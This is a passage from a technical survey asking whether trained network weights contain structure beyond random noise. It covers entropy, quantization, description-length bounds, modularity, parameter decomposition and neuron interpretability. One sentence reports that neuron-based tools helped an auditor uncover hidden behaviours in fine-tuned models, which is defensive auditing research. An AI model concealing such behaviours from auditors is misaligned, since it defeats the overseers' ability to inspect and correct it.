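| Six large groups of weights in Nemotron-H-8B | 2.58 to 2.70 |
| Noise with the heavier tails of a Laplace distribution | 2.832 |
| Noise with a power-law tail | 2.891 |

The trained weights have slightly more exponent entropy than the Gaussian noise. In *NeuralZip*, Bravo, Horváth and colleagues (2026) found an even larger excess, with entropies of 2.69 to 3.35 bits across a range of models. Part of the excess comes from pooling matrices of different scales. For Gemma 3 1B, one shared code needed 2.90 bits per exponent, while a separate code for each matrix needed 2.62. Bravo and colleagues also tracked the exponents through the first 1,000 steps of training. Adam increased their entropy in small dense networks and transformers, while AdamW and Muon left it fairly stable. So the low entropy is present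 from the start, and training does not seem to lower it.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *To Compress or Not?*, take the opposite view. They call concentrated exponents a statistical law of trained models and attribute them to heavy-tailed noise in gradient descent. In their theory, trained weights follow an $\alpha$-stable distribution, a family that includes the normal distribution at $\alpha=2$ and has heavier tails as $\alpha$ falls. The theory can't distinguish trained weights from untrained ones, because a Gaussian initialization is also $\alpha$-stable, with $\alpha=2$.

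The entropy limit that Yang and colleagues give also moves in the wrong direction as tails get heavier. They derive exponent probabilities proportional to $2^{-\alpha|k|}$ and state that the entropy is at most $\alpha/(1-2^{-\alpha})$, which falls from 2.67 bits at $\alpha=2$ to 2 bits at $\alpha=1$, where the tails are heavier. But the entropy of their distribution rises from about 1.8 to 2.9 bits between the same two cases, so it exceeds the limit at $\alpha=1$. Heavier tails spread the exponents out, as the table also shows.

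Coding each weight separately ignores how the weights are arranged. When Bravo and colleagues coded neighbouring exponents in pairs, they saved another 0.007 to 0.235 bits per exponent, and groups of four saved 0.016 to 0.429. Independent noise of uniform scale would give almost no such saving. This is only weak evidence of structure in how the weights are arranged, because neighbouring weights may just belong to a row or layer whose weights are all large or all small.

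The signs are harder still to compress. In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) replaced every weight with its sign, +1 or −1, and compared the singular values of sampled square blocks with those of blocks of random signs. The two distributions matched closely in two image models and in TinyLlama, a small language model. Sampling blocks makes this test less sensitive, though. The faint sign pattern described in the section on spectra would produce an outlying singular value in the full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of signs, but not in a block 512 entries wide.

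Sakai and Ichikawa also found that low-rank matrices approximate the absolute values of the weights much better than their signs. Gaussian noise shows the same contrast. Its absolute values are all positive, so a rank-1 matrix with their average in every position captures $2/\pi$, or 64%, of their squared norm. Its signs are independent coin flips, so no rank-1 matrix captures more than a tiny share of their squared norm when the noise matrix is large.

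They infer a "one-bit wall" for compression because each random sign takes one bit to store. At half a bit per sign, a compressor must get at least 11% of the signs wrong. But the limit applies only to a method that has to preserve every sign equally well. The sign of a weight close to zero hardly matters, and a pruned weight has no sign to store.

### Rounding weights to a few values

Quantization saves much more space by storing approximate weights. For independent Gaussian numbers with variance $\sigma^2$, information theory gives the smallest mean squared error that any method can achieve with $R$ bits per number:

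$$D(R)=\sigma^2\,2^{-2R}.$$

Each extra bit cuts this error by a factor of four. At four bits it is $\sigma^2/256$, or about 0.4% of the squared norm, so a typical error is one-sixteenth of a typical weight. Reaching this limit requires encoding very many weights together. A simpler method rounds each weight separately to one of 16 well-chosen values, which leaves an error of about 0.95%. If a layer's inputs are independent and have equal variance, its outputs after this rounding have a correlation of about 0.995 with the original outputs. Four-bit rounding therefore changes a random layer less than deleting the half of its weights that are smallest in magnitude, which removes 7% of the squared norm.

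In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's above-chance benchmark performance remains after quantization. The table compares their results for three Qwen3 models with the errors for Gaussian noise.

| Bits per weight | Smallest possible error on noise | Error on noise, weights rounded separately | Qwen3-0.6B keeps | Qwen3-8B keeps | Qwen3-14B keeps |
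|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0015% | 0.004% | 100.7% | 100.2% | 100.1% |
| 4 | 0.39% | 0.95% | 70.8% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 3.5% | 30.6% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 11.7% | 6.3% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

The larger models keep nearly all of their performance at four bits and almost none at two. As with moderate pruning, this tolerance is not evidence of learned structure, because any network that can tolerate errors of about 1% in every layer, but not 10%, would show the same pattern.

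At three bits, rounding every weight to the nearest available value left Llama-3-8B with 39.3% of its performance. GPTQ, which Zhou and colleagues also used for the Qwen3 results above, kept 67.5%. Like SparseGPT, GPTQ uses sample text to keep each layer's outputs close to the originals. If the inputs to a layer were independent and equally variable, GPTQ would do no better than rounding, so its advantage, like Wanda's over magnitude pruning, points to structure in the activations.

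The rounded weights may themselves be compressible. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, surveyed models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights. In formats that scale small blocks of weights separately, the stored size was 1.1 to 1.3 times the entropy, similar to the ratio of about 1.15 for four-bit Gaussian noise in blocks of 128. In plain four-bit formats, the ratio reached 6 to 10. That is far above Gaussian noise, which gives only about 1.6 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix if one scale covers each matrix. The likely cause of the high ratio is that a few very large weights stretch the scale so far that most of the others round to zero.

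### Incoherence processing

A technique called incoherence processing deals with these large weights by rotating the matrix before rounding it. A rotation $Q$ changes directions but preserves lengths, so $QQ^\top$ is the identity and

$$Wx=(WQ)(Q^\top x).$$

The engineer stores a rounded version of $WQ$ and rotates the inputs to match. Apart from the rounding error, the layer's output is unchanged.

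Suppose one row of $W$ is (10, 1, −1, 0), and take

$$Q=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rotated row is (5, 4, 6, 5). Its squared entries still add up to 102, but the largest entry has dropped from 10 to 6, so a fixed number of evenly spaced values can cover the range in finer steps. In a row of 4,096 weights, a similar rotation with random signs makes every new entry a sum of 4,096 small contributions, so a histogram of the new entries is close to a bell curve. Even a weight 30 times the typical size changes each new entry by less than half the size of a typical weight. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) lists rotation among the common ways to preserve a model's performance.

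Making weights more Gaussian by rotating them helps practical quantizers, which can't exploit uneven entries and do better without them. An ideal compressor would have gained from the unevenness that the rotation hides, because the normal distribution is the hardest to compress for a given variance.

Whether a matrix's entries look random therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. A histogram of the entries could show clear structure in $W$ and none in $WQ$, even though the two versions of the layer compute the same thing. $W$ and $WQ$ have the same singular values, so the spectrum is a more dependable guide than the entries.

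### Longer training and rounding

Sensitivity to rounding may be evidence of learning, even if four-bit tolerance is not. Rounding the weights of an untrained language model does no harm, because the model predicts at chance level before and after. Any damage from rounding therefore depends on something training put into the weights, and several groups have studied how this damage grows.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models and fitted the rise in loss after quantization to

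$$\delta=C\,\frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}}\,e^{-P/\gamma},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $N$ the number of weights, $P$ the number of bits per weight after rounding, and the rest are fitted constants. The two exponents came out similar, so the damage depends roughly on the number of tokens per weight. Beyond some amount of data, further training makes the quantized model worse, even though the original keeps improving. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training compresses more information into the weights, so that the same rounding error destroys more of it.

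*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints of the Pythia models. In its fitted formula, doubling the training data increases the damage from quantization by 44%, and going from four bits to three multiplies it by almost five. The formula predicts severe damage at two and three bits for models trained on 100 trillion tokens.

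Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping replied in October 2025 that neither result separates the effect of more data from the effect of the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Developers usually reduce the learning rate toward the end of training, and in many runs they reduce it gradually throughout. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantized hundreds of checkpoints from public training runs, covering models with up to 32 billion weights and training on up to 15 trillion tokens. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, was trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. Its quantization error rose quickly at the beginning, stayed roughly level for most of this period, and rose sharply again only once the learning rate began to fall.

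They then trained a model with 160 million weights on budgets from about 10 billion to 100 billion tokens, ending each run with a similar learning-rate decay. Quantization error after the decay was about the same for every budget. The amount of data still had some effect. The error rose slightly even at a constant learning rate, and in a 70-million-weight model it grew with the budget, though more slowly than under the schedule Kumar and colleagues used.

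The reply fits an explanation in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* better than it fits the paper's formula. While the weights still change a lot from step to step, the model can't rely on their exact values, and a small rounding error is like the changes it already tolerates. Once the steps become small, the weights settle and their finer digits begin to matter. Sensitivity to rounding therefore shows that a model has learned something, but it depends too strongly on the learning-rate schedule to measure how much.

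### Short descriptions and generalization

A better test of learned structure asks how short a description can be while still preserving what the network does. A theorem connects this length to performance on new data. Fix a code for describing networks before looking at the training data. If a network has a description of $K$ bits and the $n$ training examples are independent, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

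$$\text{error on new data}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{K\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is because there are only $2^K$ descriptions of length $K$. Any one bad network is very unlikely to do well on all the training examples by luck, and with few candidates, it is unlikely that any bad one will.

Suppose a classifier has a million weights and misclassifies 2% of a million training images. At 16 bits per weight, the last term is about 2.35, and the bound is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. If someone can compress the classifier to 10,000 bits without increasing its training error, the term falls to 0.059 (taking $\delta=0.01$), and the error on new images is at most about 8%.

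Random labels provide a control. If a coin flip decides whether each image is labeled "cat" or "dog", every classifier has an error rate of 50% on new images. The theorem implies that a classifier with a 10,000-bit description almost certainly gets at least 44% of the training labels wrong. A network can fit a million random labels, but only if its description is long enough to contain them. A description much shorter than the labels, combined with a low training error, therefore shows something that a pruning mask or a histogram of the weights can't, which is that the data had a pattern and the network learned it.

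For language models, the size of the bound depends on what counts as an independent example. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If all the tokens were independent, the gap between its error rates on training and new tokens would be at most 5.4 percentage points with 16-bit weights and 2.7 with four-bit weights. But tokens in the same document depend on one another. If only documents count as independent examples, and each has 1,000 tokens, the bound with four-bit weights rises to 86 points. Lowering it to 10 points would require compressing the weights to about 0.05 bits each.

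Rounding can't get close to that figure, but a description doesn't have to list every weight. If a model is trained inside a small random subspace, as in the intrinsic dimension experiments, anyone can rebuild its billions of weights from its starting point, a short seed for the random directions, and the few thousand numbers learned in training. Restricting training this way usually reduces performance somewhat, so a useful bound has to balance a shorter description against a higher training error.

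### How much a weight can memorize

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random data to measure how much information training can store in a network. They trained small transformers on sequences of tokens drawn uniformly at random, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. If there are 1,024 possible tokens, storing one takes 10 bits. If the trained model gives the correct token a probability of 1/4, a code based on the model's predictions needs only 2 bits, so the model has memorized the other 8. Morris and colleagues added up the memorized bits over the whole dataset and repeated the experiment with larger datasets until the total stopped growing.

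The total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits. Averaged over sixteen model shapes, 16-bit weights held 3.51 bits each and 32-bit weights held 3.83, so doubling the precision added only 0.32 bits per weight. On real text, models memorized until they reached capacity. With more data than they could hold, they memorized less about particular passages and began to learn patterns that carried over to new text.

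*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the figure of 3.6 with Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier finding that transformers store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight when they learn synthetic facts.

These figures help explain why entropy is a poor test of training. A freshly initialized weight has about 10.5 bits of entropy and stores nothing about the training data. After training, it still has roughly 10.5 to 11 bits, of which perhaps 3.6 at most store anything about the data. A compressor that only counts how often each value occurs can't distinguish those bits from the rest. The 3.6 figure is an estimate for one family of architectures and one way of training, so weights trained with better methods might store more.

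A model full of memorized noise and a model that has learned a rule could easily have the same entropy, but the one that learned a rule may compress to far fewer bits without any change in what it does. A description of the other model has to contain the random sequences, so it needs at least as many bits as the model has memorized.

### Programs that look like noise

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No algorithm can compute it in general, and a compressor gives only an upper limit, which can be very loose. For example, a network's starting weights normally come from a pseudorandom generator, so a short program and a seed are enough to reproduce billions of them exactly. Yet any code based on the frequencies of their values needs about 10.5 bits per weight.

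Failing to compress a set of weights therefore doesn't prove that they are random. Even a program that is incompressible can do something orderly. Let $p$ be the shortest program that answers every question exactly as some trained language model does. No compressor can shorten $p$ by more than the length of the matching decompressor. If one could, the decompressor and the compressed file would together form a program that behaves the same way and is shorter than $p$.

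So $p$ contains no such pattern. Its bits would be indistinguishable from coin flips by any statistical test whose findings a compressor could use to save more than a small, fixed number of bits. But $p$ would still give answers as coherent as the original model's, and changing a few of its bits would probably break it.

Trained networks are far from the limit of compression, since engineers can round their weights to four bits with little loss in performance. However, as a compression method approaches that limit, the compressed model looks more like noise, even though it still does the same thing.

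## Modules and separable parts

Researchers can study a trained network one part at a time only if it has separable parts, or modules, which they define in two ways. A structural module is a group of neurons connected strongly to one another and weakly to the rest of the network. A functional module is a piece of the network whose removal damages one ability and leaves the others intact. Researchers can look for structural modules in the weights alone, but to find functional ones they have to run the network with pieces removed and test which abilities it loses.

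Tightly connected groups of neurons don't necessarily correspond to separate abilities. A group might contribute a little to every ability, and a single ability might depend on a few weights in every layer.

### The normalized cut

To look for structural modules, researchers treat the network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and the strength of the connection between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight that joins them. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) and its successor, by Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, score a division of the neurons into groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$ by its normalized cut, or n-cut:

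$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\overline{X_i})}{\operatorname{vol}(X_i)}.$$

$W(X_i,\overline{X_i})$ is the total strength of the connections that leave group $i$. $\operatorname{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of all the connections at each neuron, summed over the neurons in the group. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated.

Suppose two inputs, $a$ and $b$, feed two neurons, $c$ and $d$, through the matrix

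$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The strong connections join $a$ to $c$ and $b$ to $d$. The connections at each point have a total strength of 4, so the groups $\{a,c\}$ and $\{b,d\}$ each have a volume of 8. The connections between the two groups have a total strength of 2, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. Dividing the network by layer instead, into $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$, would cut every connection and give an n-cut of 2.

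Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so Filan and colleagues use an approximation called spectral clustering. It starts from the matrix $L=I-D^{-1}A$, where $A$ lists the connection strengths and $D$ has each neuron's total strength on its diagonal. In the example, the eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. The eigenvector for 0 has the same value at every point, so it can't separate them into groups. The eigenvector for 0.5 is +1 at $a$ and $c$ and −1 at $b$ and $d$, which gives the right division. For $k$ groups, the algorithm takes the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, uses them to give each neuron $k$ coordinates, and groups neurons whose coordinates are close.

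The four entries of this matrix have six possible arrangements. Two put the 3s on a diagonal and have an n-cut of 0.5. In the other four, the best division has an n-cut of about 1.07. A third of the shuffles therefore have the same n-cut as the original, so a network this small can't provide evidence of modules even if it divides neatly.

### Trained networks against their shuffles

Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 groups of neurons. If the groups are equally large and chosen at random, 11/12 of each group's connection strength goes to other groups, so the n-cut, which is the sum of these fractions, is about 11. Freshly initialized MLPs had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, because the algorithm can find slightly better groupings even when the weights are random.

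They trained MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and small convolutional networks, to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing. They also trained a version of VGG-16 on small colour photographs. In the convolutional networks, they clustered channels (the outputs of single filters) instead of neurons. They measured each network's clusterability before and after pruning 90% of its weights, and compared it with that of 50 copies whose weights were shuffled within each layer. The table shows how many networks were more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffled copies. An L1 penalty discourages a large sum of absolute weights, and an L2 penalty discourages a large sum of squared weights.

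| Added to training | MLPs, before / after pruning | Small convolutional networks, before / after | VGG-16, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 of 10 / 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 / 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 / 0 of 5 |
| Dropout | 10 of 10 / 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 / 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 / 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | 0 of 10 / 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 / 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 / 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | 1 of 10 / 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 / 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 / 0 of 5 |
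| Dropout and L2 penalty | – | – | 1 of 5 / 4 of 5 |

The MLPs trained without a penalty passed every time, but most of the convolutional networks failed. Some failed because they were much less clusterable than their shuffles, which also makes them far from random. Unpruned VGG networks trained with no dropout or penalty had an average n-cut of 8.19, while their shuffles averaged 3.82. One plausible reason for the gap is that training attaches most of the large weights to the same well-connected neurons, and shuffling scatters them into small, nearly isolated clumps.

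The modules were weak even where the test succeeded. Pruning lowered the n-cut of the digit-reading MLPs from 10.02 to 8.88, but the n-cut of their shuffled versions also fell, from 10.17 to 9.18, so most of the drop came from having fewer weights. Dropout widened the gap after pruning, with an n-cut of 8.35 for the trained networks and 9.25 for the shuffled ones. Dividing an n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group, which was about 70% in the pruned dropout networks and 77% in their shuffled versions.

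Filan and colleagues also tested six image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. Each was more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but the size of the gap varied a lot. VGG-16 had an n-cut of 7.80, against an average of 8.21 for its shuffles. ResNet-50 had 4.125 against 4.185, a gap of about 60 standard deviations but only half a percentage point of the connection strength. Inception v3 had the lowest n-cut, 2.91, but its shuffles had 2.94. Its designers built it from parallel branches, which stay in place when weights are shuffled within layers.

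### Where the clusters come from

To test whether gradient descent produces clusters regardless of what it is learning, Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of pure noise with random labels. The networks learned nothing, and their n-cuts stayed at their initial level even after 1,000 passes through the data. With only 3,000 noise images, networks trained without dropout memorized all the labels. After pruning, all ten of these networks were more clusterable than all of their shuffles, by about as much as networks trained on real digits. Clusters therefore accompany learning, even when the network only memorizes noise. In this respect they are weaker evidence than a short description of the network, because a network that has memorized random labels cannot have a short description.

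Another experiment used tasks that can be split into separate parts. One dataset put two digits side by side and asked for their sum modulo 10, so a network could read each digit separately and then combine the results. In the control, both digits were the same and the network only had to name it. After pruning, the addition networks had an n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles, a much wider gap than the control's 8.92 against 9.04. The same experiment with clothing images showed a smaller difference between tasks. If networks used separate regions for separate kinds of input, training on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines should also have given a lower n-cut than training on either alone, but the n-cuts for the mixtures fell in between.

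The starting weights matter at least as much as the task. Filan and colleagues randomly assigned each hidden neuron one of ten tags. Before training as usual, they multiplied the initial weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and those between neurons with different tags by 0.6. The pruned digit-reading networks had an n-cut of 5.75 instead of 8.88, with almost the same accuracy (98.3% compared with 98.4%). A network's n-cut, like its stable rank, is thus a poor guide to how well it does its task.

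The n-cut also depends on details that don't affect what a network computes. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to its input) while halving its outgoing weights changes the graph but not the network's outputs. Filan and colleagues corrected for such rescaling when they trained networks to have a low n-cut, but the basic measure doesn't include this correction.

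### Removing one ability

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás and colleagues looked for functional modules by freezing a trained network's weights and learning a pruning mask for one subtask of the network's task. A penalty pushed every mask entry toward 0 unless the subtask needed that weight. The surviving weights were the candidate module.

A mask that performs the subtask is weak evidence by itself, because a search can also find masks that make random weights useful (see the section on pruning). Csordás and colleagues therefore also inverted the mask, deleting the candidate module and keeping everything else. If the module is needed only for its own subtask, the remaining network should fail at that subtask and still do well at the other. The search did not optimize for this result, so it is much less likely to occur by luck.

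"Are Neural Nets Modular?" reports that networks often develop specialized weights but fail to reuse them. A programmer who had to add two pairs of numbers would write one addition routine and call it twice, but a trained network tends to learn the operation separately each time it is needed. A network can therefore pass the deletion test for modules, in which removing certain weights disables one function and leaves others intact, and still not be organized like a well-written program. This duplication also makes networks slower to inspect, because someone who has understood one copy of an operation still has to find and check the others.

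### Neurons that activate together

Researchers have grouped neurons in the MLP layers of language models by how often they are active on the same words. If only a few groups are active at a time, the model can skip the others to save computation. These groups fall between the two kinds of module because they are based on the model's behaviour, but neurons that activate together may still do different things.

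Co-activation needs a careful null model. The obvious one shuffles each neuron's activations across inputs, which keeps how often it is active and removes any coordination. But random neurons would fail this test too. Suppose a layer's inputs vary equally in 20 directions, and its neurons have random weights. Two neurons that each activate half the time would both activate on 25% of inputs if they were independent. The inputs to two random neurons typically have a correlation $\rho$ of about 0.22 in size, and for normally distributed inputs the joint rate is

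$$\frac14+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi},$$

which is about 28.5% when $\rho$ is positive. A few thousand inputs would make that difference unmistakable. The activations of real language models often concentrate in few directions, so groups of co-active neurons should appear before any training. A fair comparison would cluster the same model at initialization on the same text.

### Splitting the weights into components

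Both kinds of module assign whole neurons or whole weights to a part. Parameter decomposition relaxes this by letting several parts share a weight. It writes the weights as a sum of components,

$$W=\sum_c P_c,$$

each as large as the original set of weights but much simpler. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three requirements. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each component should involve few matrices and have low rank.

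The 2 by 2 matrix from the first section can illustrate this. It splits into

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose a weight matrix takes two inputs and has singular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Splitting it by column gives two rank-1 components, one for each input. If only one input is ever nonzero at a time, only one component is needed at a time. Splitting the matrix along its singular directions also gives two rank-1 components, but both are needed for every such input. The better split depends on the data, so nobody could find it from the spectrum.

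*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component of the weights matters, keeps the most important components, and trains them to reproduce the network's output on their own. Clustering neurons would miss some of this structure, because a mechanism can span several neurons or layers and a network can have more mechanisms than neurons. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* replaced the gradient estimates with a procedure that randomly removes components that are supposed to be unnecessary. Both methods recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks.

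*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies the approach to a language model using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. The aim is still to find components, only a few of which are causally important on each input. The adversarial part matters because a component can seem unnecessary when a few others are removed at random, but be needed when a particular combination is missing.

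A decomposition is evidence of learned structure only if it does better than a decomposition of random weights. Any matrix, even pure noise, can be split into its columns as in the example, and if few inputs are active at once, few columns are needed. The data can therefore partly explain why a decomposition needs few components at once. The natural control is to decompose the untrained network into the same number of components and count how many it needs at once on the same inputs.

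### Scores that random transformers also get

Work on sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool for interpreting activations, showed the need for such a control. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each of a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. If it works well, each direction, or feature, stands for one recognizable thing. Researchers score features in bulk by having a language model read passages that activate a feature and write a description of it. A model then uses that description to predict which other passages will activate the feature.

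In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues applied autoencoders to transformers with randomly initialized weights. The random transformers scored about as well as trained ones on some of the usual measures. A random network still transmits information about the word it is processing, so an autoencoder can find a direction that is active on one word or a few similar ones. "Active on the word *river*" is an accurate and easily tested description of such a direction, but it describes the text, and the direction can exist without training.

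One reply is that the scores are flawed. The paper was first titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and its later title attributes the result to the metrics. On this view, trained and random transformers may have quite different features, but a score that rewards any describable pattern doesn't distinguish them. Another reply is to test features by intervening. A random transformer predicts text at chance level, so removing one of its features can't damage an ability. If removing a feature from a trained model eliminates its knowledge of a particular fact and little else, that is an effect no random transformer can show.

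### What single neurons do

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Many neurons activate on apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The leading explanation, superposition, was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so unrelated concepts share a neuron. If this were generally true, individual neurons would look like arbitrary mixtures of concepts even in a highly organized network.

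Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that MLP neurons are as good as sparse autoencoder features for describing a model's computation with few units. They built a method for tracing circuits, the small sets of units responsible for a behaviour, directly from neurons.

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in his October 2026 essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". A famous neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 activates on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken this as a sign of arbitrary mixing, but Cammarata thinks the neuron detects pointed shapes. Hindustan Times reports in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata calls the usual pattern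 recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related meanings the way a branch sprouts smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

Cammarata estimates that in the open language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron can have two jobs while each of its poles has only one. In GPT-2 XL, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. A project that Cammarata ran at OpenAI in 2023 interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons, but thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating the two studies as a jump from 1.7% to 90% on the same test. The models, tools and standard for a good explanation all changed.

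Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The objection is reasonable, because "pointed shapes" was found by searching for something shared by the images that activate the neuron, and a long enough search will find a shared feature in many arbitrary collections. Such a description is weak evidence until it predicts the neuron's response to new images, and the dobermann and the snail provide some initial evidence that it does. Nanda also doubts that explaining each neuron would give a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless could contribute to a harmful plan when it is active together with another.

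*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion from Goodfire, tests how well descriptions predict when neurons activate and includes baselines made from random directions. These baselines are the right comparison for judging randomness because a random direction blends all the neurons in a layer. If such blends were as easy to describe as single neurons, the neurons would have no special status. Tigges and colleagues conclude that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

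Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output. When an MLP neuron activates, it adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the model's running representation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B pushes the model toward the word "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when a prompt is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has a consistent effect on the output even though the prompts that activate it seem unrelated.

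Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't count cases where a neuron contributes unrelated concepts in different contexts. When they moved neurons' outputs between layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. Factual knowledge is thus spread across many neurons but still partly interpretable, which is evidence against a separate module for each fact.

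In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical safety tasks that a random direction would be unlikely to do well. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

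The spectral tests could not have found this kind of structure, because a rotation can mix a matrix's neurons together without changing its spectrum. This mixing matters because the nonlinear function that follows acts on each neuron separately.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

A network with readable neurons can still have large circuits, because each neuron may connect to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI tried to obtain small circuits by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training. The network has to learn its task with few connections from the start, whereas pruning removes connections from a finished model.

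For each of a set of simple tasks, they then pruned these models to the smallest circuit that still performed the task. They did the same for ordinary dense models with a comparable loss on their training text. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. More accurate circuits in the sparse models needed more connections.

Pruning toward a task can create a circuit as well as find one, so the OpenAI researchers also deleted only the units in a circuit, a tiny fraction of the model. Performance on the task fell severely. This test follows the same logic as the inverted masks. It shows that the sparse models were using those circuits for the task, but not that the circuits had no other use.

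The 16-fold difference shows that two models can predict text about equally well while one spreads a simple behaviour over many more connections. A compact arrangement is therefore possible, but ordinary training doesn't find it. The OpenAI researchers also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with linear maps called bridges that translate between the two sets of activations. A bridge could let someone study a behaviour in the sparse model, which is easier to read, and then look for its counterpart in the dense one.

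*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether even a single weight can be explained. It examined a weight-sparse model that writes code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the 70-million-parameter Pythia as a dense control. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models were interpretable on their own (the zeros need no explanation), but this was not true of the dense models. A weight in a dense model can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so it may have no single meaning even when the neurons it connects have clear ones.

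## What stays random after training

Training starts from random weights, so much of their noise can remain afterward. In one family of image classifiers, nearly all of the noise remains, and training mostly stretches it along a few directions.

### Rainbow networks

The null model that keeps each layer's covariance, described in the first section, comes from what Guth and colleagues call a rainbow network. In its Gaussian version, the covariance matrix $C$ is the only thing a layer learns, and its weights are

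$$W=G\,C^{1/2}.$$

The entries of $G$ are independent normal noise, and $C^{1/2}$ stretches that noise along the principal directions of $C$. For example, the 2 by 2 matrix from the first section has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). If we take the mean as zero, the rows have a variance of 22.5 along the direction (1, 1) and 2.5 along (1, −1), so the standard deviations are about 4.74 and 1.58. To make a new neuron, we draw two random numbers, say 1 and −0.5, multiply each by the standard deviation for its direction, and add unit vectors along the two directions in those amounts. This gives about (2.8, 3.9).

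When one layer's neurons are redrawn, the next layer's weights no longer fit, because they were trained on the old neurons. The new neurons provide much the same information in a different mixture, so Guth and colleagues run the training images through both versions of the layer and find the rotation that best maps the new activations onto the old ones. They rotate the next layer's covariance to match, draw that layer's neurons, and repeat the process for each later layer.

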